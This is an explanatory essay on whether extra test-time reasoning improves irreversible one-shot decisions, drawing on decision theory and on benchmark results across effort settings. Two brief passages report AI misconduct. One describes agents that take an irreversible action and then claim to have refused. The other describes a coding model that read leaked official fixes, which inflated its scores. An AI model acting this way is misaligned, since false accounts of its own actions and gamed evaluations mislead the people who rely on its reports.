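# Does extra test-time reasoning improve high-stakes one-shot decisions?

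## What are extra reasoning and a one-shot decision?

Test-time reasoning is the intermediate text that a language model generates between receiving a question and giving its answer. Users of current models can ask for more or less of it. Extra reasoning takes more time and money, and it often improves answers to mathematics and programming problems. Whether it also improves a decision that someone must make once and live with is a separate question. Answering it requires some vocabulary for how language models produce text and how decision theorists score choices.

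### How a model reasons before it answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks of characters and often whole common words. Tokens are usually built by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate this in *Large Language Models* with the string "abcababc". Replacing the most frequent pair, "ab", with d gives "dcddc", and replacing "dc" with e then gives "ede", which shortens the string from eight symbols to three. Run on large amounts of text, the same procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats.

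Since each new token depends on the earlier ones, earlier text can serve as a model's working memory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an analysis of why models state falsehoods confidently, gives the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A model receives the word as tokens, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the individual letters. The model DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by first writing the word out letter by letter and keeping a tally.

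Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Raschka recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI's o1 popularized these models in 2024, and that DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with details of its training recipe. The recipe rewards a model for final answers that a program can check. Such answers are common in mathematics and code, but many important decisions don't have them, which is one reason not to assume that gains in mathematics and code carry over to those decisions.

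Test-time compute is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. In a reasoning model, most of the extra computation goes into the reasoning trace. A single answer may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide. OpenAI bills for these tokens but does not show them, so a customer may have only the final answer as evidence of how the model reached its recommendation.

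### Three ways to buy more thinking

Users ordinarily request extra reasoning through an effort setting. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic offers five levels, and its *Effort* page describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Older Claude models took a number of tokens instead. For those models, testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, translates "low" into 4,096 tokens and the top levels into 32,000. A model may do more or less thinking than the user requests, so careful experiments record both amounts.

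OpenAI recommends its second-highest reasoning level only where a customer's own tests show a clear benefit, and Anthropic warns that gains above "high" on Claude Fable 5.2 are uneven and depend on the task. Testing first is sensible for a business with thousands of similar queries, but someone making a single decision has at best a set of similar questions to test on.

Researchers also use forced continuation to extend a model's reasoning. A reasoning model ends its trace by generating a special end-of-thinking token. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked that token and appended the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop; after "Wait", it rereads the question, recounts and finds three. On a set of 30 competition problems, the technique raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to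 17. The gain had flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the token too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Other groups have varied the method. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used two versions, one that repeats "Wait" a chosen number of times and one that repeats it until the trace reaches an exact token count. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a trained token, which did better in the cases where "Wait" helped.

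Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the apparent benefit of length in such experiments appeared because experimenters had cut the shorter traces off early. A model interrupted halfway through a calculation does badly, so accuracy rises as the limit loosens, but never beyond what the model reaches without a limit. Adding "Wait" can also fail to help. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a small Qwen model trained under a limit of about 4,000 tokens responded to "Wait" by using more tokens, but they did not bring back the usual gains from longer reasoning.

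The remaining way to add reasoning is parallel sampling, which means generating several separate reasoning traces for one question and combining their answers, most simply by majority vote. The traces differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. In a single long trace, later steps can build on earlier progress but also on earlier mistakes. Separate traces cannot build on each other's progress, but a mistake in one does not carry over to the others. Whether voting gives better answers than a single long trace with the same amount of computation is an empirical question.

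### A choice made once

A one-shot decision has three features. There is no retry, no feedback arrives before the outcome, and the loss cannot be recovered. Suppose an accounts clerk asks a model whether to pay a supplier whose bank details changed last week. If the new details belong to a thief, the money is gone, and the clerk finds out only afterwards. (A phone call to the supplier would help, but then the clerk is no longer deciding on the model's reasoning alone.)

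Irreversibility comes in degrees. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents, which are models that use software tools, by what it takes to reverse them. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is exactly reversible, since the agent can delete it. Sending an email or booking a ticket is only "compensable", because the agent can send a correction or cancel the ticket for a fee, but can't unsend the email or recover the fee. Settling a payment, or deleting unique data without a backup, is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues point out that improving the model doesn't change how reversible an action is, since better planning doesn't give the agent a way to undo it.

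The timing of abstention (deciding not to answer or act because the grounds are insufficient) therefore matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused, when a refusal can no longer prevent it.

Most evidence about reasoning models comes from benchmarks rather than one-shot decisions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and accuracy is the share a model gets right, so 80 correct out of 100 is 80%. This average may not match the model's chance of success on any individual question. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine a model facing two tasks. One comes up three-quarters of the time, and the model succeeds at it with probability 0.2; at the other it succeeds with probability 0.8. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, but the chance of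 success on a single decision is either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the task.

Some published scores are based on several attempts rather than a single choice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes. That suits programming, where a developer can run the tests and throw away the failures. A stricter measure, written pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed.

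*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how far apart these scores are on 500 software repair tasks. One coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% when any of five attempts counted and 15.5% when all five had to succeed. If the agent had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each independent attempt, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The gap also appears with newer models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of one group of 48 analytical tasks, and all three times on 31.2%. Someone making a one-shot decision gets only one attempt and has no test suite to identify a correct answer among several.

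### Judging the choice and the confidence

Accuracy counts every error equally, whereas regret measures how much expected value an error loses. It is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action chosen. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) computes regret for simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns 0, apart from a tiny handling charge that applies either way. If the sample is good with probability p, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. In one case, p was about 0.9998, and the model, answering without reasoning first, rejected the sample. Its regret was about 0.9996, nearly the largest possible in this setting. If p had been 0.51, the regret from rejecting the sample would have been 0.02.

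Regret also depends on the evidence for a decision rather than on luck. Accepting a sample at p = 0.9998 has zero regret even if the sample turns out to be bad. This fits the usual standard for choices made once. In the textbook section *One-Off Decisions*, a rational agent acting for a single step chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The average is over the ways this one choice might turn out, so the rule does not depend on repeating the choice.

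A one-shot decision depends on the probabilities of its possible outcomes. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not ensure that a model can tell cases apart. If 80% of suspicious payments are genuine, a model that gives every one of them an 80% chance of being genuine is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish a genuine payment from a fraud. Calibration also describes many forecasts together, not a single one. One payment that turns out to be fraudulent does not show that 80% was wrong, so the evidence for trusting a model's confidence in a single case has to come from similar cases.

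### When to act at all

Let a right action gain G, let a wrong one lose L, and let declining be worth 0. If the action is right with probability p, its expected value is

pG − (1 − p)L.

Acting beats declining when this is positive. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L, and so

p > L/(L + G).

The threshold is 0.9 when G = 1 and L = 9, 0.5 when the stakes are equal, and 0.99 when the loss is 99 times the gain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for models that may decline to answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of λ for an error, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

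Ordinary benchmark grading sets L = 0. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so the threshold is zero and guessing is never worse than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of right-or-wrong grading. A high score on such benchmarks shows that a model's best guess is often right, but it shows little about whether the model can recognize the guesses that nobody should act on.

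Suppose the clerk earns a $1,000 discount by paying on time if the details are genuine, but loses $9,000 if they are not. Paying has an expected value of −$500 if the probability that they are genuine is 0.85, and +$500 if it is 0.95. "Genuine" is the most likely answer in both cases, but the clerk should pay only in the second. The clerk therefore needs an accurate probability as well as the most likely answer. If the true probability is 0.80 but the model gives 0.95, the clerk will pay at an expected loss of $1,000, even though "genuine" is still the most likely answer. He et al. note that their derivation has a similar limitation, because the rule assumes the true probability of being correct, which a model's uncertainty may not match.

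Extra reasoning can therefore matter without changing the answer, by moving the confidence across the threshold. There are two main hypotheses about what it does. The first is that more thinking improves the choice, because the model catches slips and weighs considerations it would otherwise have missed. Regret then falls as the trace grows, and any rise in confidence is justified. The second is that more thinking mainly adds confident justification. The model settles on an answer early, and the rest of the trace is post-hoc reasoning, which supports that answer without having produced it. The choice stays about as good as it was, while the case for it gets longer and more persuasive. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) draws the practical contrast for biased judgments. Either deliberation reduces the bias, and more computing power is a remedy, or it does not, and people may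 trust a long deliberation more even though the judgment is no better.

Both hypotheses can be true, for different models or different questions, but a worse possibility is that extra reasoning harms the answer. Researchers call it overthinking when a model reasons past the point where it helps, whether this only wastes tokens or also makes the answer worse. Inverse scaling is a measured drop in performance as a resource increases, in this case the length of the reasoning. A clerk who sees the model's confidence rise from 0.85 to 0.95 after longer reasoning cannot tell from the number alone which of these has happened.

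## Why would more thinking improve a choice that cannot be undone?

The accounts clerk's model may have enough facts to decide whether to pay the supplier and still get its first answer wrong because it has not worked out what those facts imply. More reasoning can improve the choice without new facts. A perfectly rational agent would gain nothing from more reasoning because it would already have drawn every conclusion. But Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Real agents must also decide how long to think, which computer scientists call metareasoning.

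### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave metareasoning its standard form in 1991 by treating each computation as an action with a benefit and a penalty. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision, assuming the agent thinks optimally from then on, minus a penalty for all that thinking. The assumption matters because a partial calculation may not improve the decision until the agent finishes it. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the stopping rule to language models, which should stop thinking and act when no further computation has positive value.

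For a choice between two options the definition reduces to simple arithmetic. Let S be the difference in value between the right option and the wrong one. Let c be the chance that further thinking corrects a wrong choice, and d the chance that it spoils a right one, both as shares of all cases. Then

value of thinking = S(c − d) − cost.

The difference c − d is the change in accuracy. If thinking raises the chance of a correct choice from 70% to 75%, and the choice is worth $1 million, the improvement is worth 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000. If the extra reasoning uses 100,000 tokens at $50 per million, it costs $5, so it pays for itself if it raises accuracy by more than 0.0005 percentage points. On a $10 question, the same reasoning would have to raise accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

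Diminishing returns therefore hardly matter when the stakes are high and reasoning costs little. If four successive $5 stretches of reasoning on the $1 million choice add 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, the last is still worth $100, twenty times its price. But a stretch that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points loses $1,000. Someone making one expensive choice should therefore look for the point where accuracy starts to fall, rather than the point where it levels off, as a firm with thousands of low-stakes queries should.

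The point at which extra thinking stops improving accuracy is hard to find. If extra thinking changes whether the answer is right in 5% of cases, a test with 1,000 questions measures the net change in accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so it will often miss a one-point drop. Detecting a drop of 0.1 points would take roughly 200,000 questions. Accuracy can therefore look flat on an ordinary benchmark even if extra thinking lowers it by one point, which is an expected loss of $10,000 on a choice where a mistake loses $1 million.

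More thinking can also help a model on some questions and hurt it on others. Suppose it corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. On questions where the model starts at 70% accuracy, it gains 6 points and loses 1.4. On questions where it starts at 95%, it gains only 1 point and loses 1.9, because there are few errors left to correct. An average gain over a mixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether more thinking would improve a decision that the model was already very likely to get right.

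Higher accuracy can still lose money at the clerk's stakes, where a correct payment gains $1,000 and a wrong one loses $9,000. If more thinking turns refusals into payments, correctly in 8% of cases and wrongly in 1%, accuracy rises by 7 points. But the expected value falls by $10 per case, since 0.08 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $9,000 = −$10.

In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) try to predict, case by case, whether further reasoning will help. They train a small network to predict four things from a reasoning model's internal activity partway through a trace: whether an answer given now would be correct, whether the answer at the natural end would be correct, whether a correct answer will be available at any later point, and whether the final answer will match the current one. If the current answer is unlikely to be correct but a later one is likely to be,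 the predictions suggest that a correction is coming. They suggest that the model may be about to lose a correct answer when the current answer is likely to be correct but the final one is unlikely to match it.

The stopping rule maximizes correctness minus a penalty for each token. On average across five sets of math problems, it used 41% fewer tokens for one small model and 51% fewer for another, without loss of accuracy. For a high-stakes choice, the user would set the penalty near zero, but the rule's predictions would still be useful for stopping before the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. However, these predictions require access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have.

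### Free evidence and free thought

A theorem that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 seems to imply that the effect of more thinking is never negative. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor can work out a horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact together with many others. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the second probability when both may be correct relative to their evidence.

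Good's answer was that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of a Bayesian, meaning an agent who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose an observation has possible results k, and let f(j, k) be the contribution of result k to the expected utility of act j, already weighted by the probability of that result. An agent who decides now must pick a single act for all results, and gets the largest achievable value of Σₖ f(j, k). An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result:

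Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because the informed agent can choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result.

In the clerk's case, if the probability that the bank details are genuine is 0.85, the best choice is to refuse, which is worth $0. Suppose the clerk can also run a free database check that confirms 90% of genuine details and 20% of false ones. If the clerk pays only after a confirmation, the expected value is 0.85 × 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.15 × 0.2 × $9,000 = $495. The clerk still pays a thief in 3% of cases, because Good's result is about the expected value before looking and does not guarantee a good outcome.

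Thinking differs from the database check because it adds no outside information. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes external information from the internal information that computing produces. Internal information is worthless to Good's ideal agent because the agent's probabilities already reflect everything that follows from the evidence. It can be valuable to an imperfect reasoner, but such a reasoner may not meet the conditions of the proof.

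Skyrms sets out those conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Gathering evidence must not change the situation, as lighting your only match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also be certain of updating correctly and of choosing the best act afterwards. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, rejects the unrestricted conclusion as plainly false and looks for the error in the proof's presuppositions. A language model can easily break the updating condition. If it writes three arguments for paying, and all three assume that the supplier's email is authentic, it may wrongly treat them as three separate pieces of evidence.

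Skyrms shows that a version of the theorem holds for pure thought if the agent trusts its later beliefs. Trust here means that the agent's present probability for a claim, given that its thinking will end with probability x for that claim, is x. The thinking can be of any kind, including sudden insight as well as calculation. But an agent can meet this condition even if its later beliefs don't deserve its trust.

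To test whether the added confidence is justified, an outsider can look at all the payments that a model first rated 85% likely to be genuine and then 95% after further reasoning. If 95% of them are genuine, the reasoning separated safe payments from unsafe ones. If only 85% are, the reasoning only raised the model's confidence, and it moved the clerk from refusing, with an expected value of $0, to paying, with an expected value of −$500. Checking only the calibration of the final estimates is a weaker test, because a model can pass it even if the reasoning erased a useful distinction in its first estimates.

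### The optimizer's curse

Longer reasoning often produces more options as well as more arguments, and picking the option that looks best introduces a bias. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. They compared estimates with "true values", meaning the expected values an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. Extra test-time compute is an attempt to get closer to those values.

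*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example in which ten options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, because the option with the highest estimate is usually one whose estimate was raised by noise. The average is 0.85 with three options and about 2.5 with a hundred. If the noise has a standard deviation of $100,000, the best-looking of ten worthless projects appears to be worth $154,000 on average.

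The inflated estimate does harm when someone compares it with an option whose value is known, such as doing nothing. It does no harm in choosing among those ten options, since they are all equally good. Suppose that all ten projects are really worth −1 and that declining is worth 0. The highest estimate now averages 0.54, and there is an 82% chance that at least one estimate is above zero. With only three projects, the chance is 40%. A model that keeps generating such plans will eventually find one that seems better than doing nothing.

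The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is much better than the rest. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) correct their earlier simulation of three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average (corrected from 0.22). At Δ = 3, it is the best one 98% of the time and the average excess is 0.07. Shared errors also reduce the selection effect, because they raise or lower all the estimates together. But they can still mislead someone deciding whether to act at all, since one false assumption can make every plan look better than declining.

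Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which is a judgment of what such options are usually worth. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 article on the problem, notes that both articles used this kind of Bayesian analysis. If true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

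m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the correction halves every estimate. The best-looking of ten options has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09, so the correction is exactly right on average. Choosing that option is still better than picking at random, which would yield 0 on average. If further thinking halves the noise, the true value of the chosen option rises to about 1.38. If it instead raises the number of options to a hundred, with the noise unchanged, the true value rises to 1.77 and the uncorrected estimate is twice that. A longer search can therefore improve the choice while increasing the amount by which the estimate overstates its value.

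When every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their ranking, only how they compare with declining. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking can also change which option ranks first. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of a box labelled as holding 50 gold coins, with an error of at most 1, and nine boxes whose labels may be off by as much as 20. The highest label among the nine is 60. A careful chooser still takes the box marked 50, which is the right choice because the other nine each hold 45 coins.

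Ben-Haim observes that the prior this remedy needs may be hard to find. Someone making a new kind of choice may have no record of what similar options turned out to be worth. Ben-Haim's alternative is to set a minimum acceptable result and pick the option that can tolerate the largest error, relative to its error range, and still reach that minimum. If the minimum is 45 coins, the box marked 60 can fall short of its label by 15, which is 0.75 times its error range. The box marked 50 can fall short by only 5, but that is five times its error range, so the method picks the box marked 50. This method needs no prior, but it still requires an honest estimate of how wrong each figure might be.

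### Effort, difficulty and contested values

Resource rationality is the view that a good reasoner maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for computation, and so should switch methods when another method would need less computation for the problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether language models do this without any explicit reward for using less computation. They gave models records of trials and asked which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome. A solver can test each pair in turn or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that do not fit.

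The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were many. This shift was smaller or nearly absent when the outcome depended on exactly one of the two variables being on, a rule under which each trial rules out fewer pairs. As the problems grew, reasoning traces got longer and the reasoning models stayed close to perfect accuracy, while a model forced to answer directly soon fell towards chance.

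This is good evidence that models adapt their effort to difficulty. But Hu and colleagues did not vary the stakes, and a resource-rational agent should also think longer about a $1 million question than about the same question for $10. Every problem also had a single, logically provable answer for a longer trace to converge on.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) proposes that extra reasoning stops helping sooner on questions that have no answer for it to converge on. When a model multiplies 47 × 83, more steps lead to 3,901 and keep leading there. Bogdan contrasts this with a hospital that has one ventilator for two patients with identical clinical profiles, a 35-year-old single parent and a 65-year-old senior physician. On Bogdan's account, three steps are enough to set out the competing moral considerations and commit to a position, but after fifteen the model may have drifted between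 framings and reached a less coherent position.

In Bogdan's theory, the extra steps do harm even if computation is free. With each step, a reasoner who is unsure how reliable its own evidence is becomes more committed to some view of that reliability, and Bogdan treats this commitment as a penalty. The argument depends heavily on whether that penalty is justified. Regret does not include it, and Good's theorem shows that an agent who uses free evidence properly cannot expect to lose by it. Bogdan accepts that, without the added penalty, Bayesian models with uncertain reliability do not generally favour stopping early. A simpler explanation for the ventilator case, which needs no new penalty, is that the model reasons badly when it has no way to check its steps, and this violates Skyrms's condition.

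Bogdan also ran an experiment with seven models, 45 questions and 7,875 responses. On 31 questions chosen to have no determinable answer, instructing the models to reason lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points compared with answering directly. There was no such loss on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized models, weaker in the two frontier systems of 2024 and 2025, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

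But the experiment scored "cannot be determined" as the correct response. It therefore shows that reasoning can make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know, which is dangerous before an irreversible act. Most of the 31 questions were long-range forecasts, for which a decision-maker would usually want a probability instead. The experiment left out the ethical dilemmas because they would have needed human graders, so the claim about value-laden choices remains untested.

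### Conditions that experiments can test

The most direct test is to interrupt a single reasoning trace at successive points, ask for a decision each time, and count the choices that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, weighting each change by what it gains or loses. The weights are needed because a model can become more accurate by acting more often and still lose money. Results should be separated by whether a question is initially easy or hard for the model, since more reasoning may help in one group and hurt in the other.

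To test whether a model's later beliefs can be trusted, experimenters need to record its confidence before and after reasoning. They can group cases by starting confidence and check whether those that rose to 95% were right 95% of the time. To test for the optimizer's curse, they need decisions where they know the true value of each option. They can then measure whether longer reasoning raises the true value of the chosen option, and whether it widens the gap between that value and the model's estimate.

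When a choice depends on values, judging whether longer reasoning corrected or spoiled it requires a standard. An experimenter can state the priorities in advance, for instance that a hospital should maximize expected years of life, and then test whether longer reasoning applies them more faithfully. That test would not show which priorities the hospital ought to have.

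## Where does longer thinking raise accuracy, and where does it lower it?

Longer thinking raises accuracy most when a problem takes several steps and the model already has the facts it needs. It helps little when a fact is missing, and it lowers accuracy on some tasks with misleading details.

### From o1 to effort settings

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that a model trained to reason solves more competition mathematics problems when it spends longer on each one. That same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that well-allocated test-time compute let a small model beat one fourteen times larger on problems the small model could partly solve, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models. In 2025, the s1 experiment forced a model to keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that with this method, accuracy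 usually rises at first, then falls as the output becomes repetitive.

Most evidence on current models compares accuracy across effort settings. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models this way, using the same tasks and prompts at each setting. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems with ten attempts at each, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 55.3% with reasoning switched off, 96.7% at low effort and 99.7% at high effort. Low effort therefore added about 41 percentage points over no reasoning, and high effort added another 3.

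The curves have different shapes for other tasks and models. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data work at large companies, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which of a word's meanings a sentence uses.

| Task | Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | Sun and colleagues |
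| Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-5.6-sol | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| Command-line tasks | GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| Company data work | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 | *Argo-Bench* |
| Company data work | Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – | *Argo-Bench* |
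| Word meanings | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* |

Longer thinking raises accuracy least where the model is already close to a perfect score. On word meanings, going from the lowest to the highest effort added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which started at 95.0%, and more than 7 points for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano, which started at 77.0%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-5.5 gained only 0.3 points on graduate-level science questions between high and extra-high effort. Even a gain that small can justify longer thinking when the stakes are high.

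On long tasks that models often fail, the gains from longer thinking continue further. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents that act in a three-dimensional world, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 35.0% of tasks at low effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Going from low to medium effort used 28,300 more tokens per task and added 4.4 percentage points, while going from high to maximum used 105,100 more and added 6.1. The gain per token fell, but going from low to maximum effort cost only $8.74 per task. The same model's success rate hardly changed in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, where it passed 23.5% of tasks at low effort, 25.3% at medium and 25.2% at high. The effect of longer thinking on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, even for the same model.

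Accuracy can also stay flat for a stretch before rising sharply. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgment of agents that run experiments and measures how often their stated ranges contain the true value. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 62% at the default setting, 76% at high effort and 97% at extra-high, where the median output grew from about 5,100 tokens to 47,000. Its scores on control tasks also improved, so it was not just widening every range. Testing only up to high effort would have missed most of the gain, which cost about $1.40 per task. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models did not improve with effort, and Qwen 3.8 reasoned at length and still scored low.

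### Declines and inflated gains at high effort

Accuracy sometimes falls at the highest effort settings. On the command-line tasks, Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% to 73.0% when Sun and colleagues raised its effort from high to maximum. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but 73 at extra-high, gaining five new tasks and losing eight. But Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. Testing whether longer thinking turns correct answers into wrong ones therefore requires more than comparing two totals.

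Some declines occur because longer reasoning fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. All 65 runs in *Argo-Bench* that filled the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. This does not explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 26.9 to 26.2 between medium and high effort, but a drop that small may be noise. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort.

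Gains from longer thinking can be misleading too when a test contains leaked answers, because a new decision has none for the model to find. Sun and colleagues also tested agents on 44 software repair tasks whose files included the project's history, which contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the experimenters removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% at both settings, although 44 tasks are too few to rule out a modest real gain. Kimi K3 still rose from 54.5% to 70.5% in the corrected version.

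The mathematics results also call for caution. Current models use extra reasoning well on problems with one definite answer, and seven of the eight models achieved or tied their best AIME score at their highest setting. But a score of 99.7% leaves too little room to tell whether still more reasoning would help or hurt. Successes on harder mathematics often combine long traces with many attempts and a proof checker. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that extending one trace, choosing among finished answers and searching over partial solutions are different algorithms that fail in different ways, so experimenters should not treat them as one "budget". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) goes further and concludes that improvement comes from varied attempts combined with a reliable way to judge them, not from length itself. A proof checker can judge attempts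 in mathematics, but the accounts clerk has no equivalent for a payment.

### Switching thinking on and thinking for longer

As on AIME, switching reasoning on produces a large gain on factual questions, and extending it produces a small one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models without access to search. One question set, SimpleQA, asks for obscure single facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Another, FRAMES, asks models to combine facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died. Models could decline to answer, so the share of false answers can change independently of accuracy.

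The table gives SimpleQA results from Zhao and colleagues with thinking off and with modest thinking, which averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" is a minimal setting that produced no reasoning tokens.

| Model | Correct, off → on (%) | False, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 |
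| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 |

With thinking on, GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer false ones. Thinking nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, but for every 100 questions it added about 10 correct answers and 19 false ones. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, that model was more useful with thinking off. Thinking added nothing to Qwen3-8B's knowledge, but it made the model decline to answer far more often, which would matter a great deal before an irreversible action. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.6% to 64.9%.

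Past that first step, accuracy mostly stopped rising. GPT-5 gained another 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, though its reasoning more than doubled in length. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on every question set. The Gemini 2.5 models improved on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning off before it finished. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens added nothing.

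As reasoning on SimpleQA grew at least eightfold, the share of false answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Zhao and colleagues traced most of these changes to how often the models answered rather than declined. Of the new false answers from gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it declined in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in the rest.

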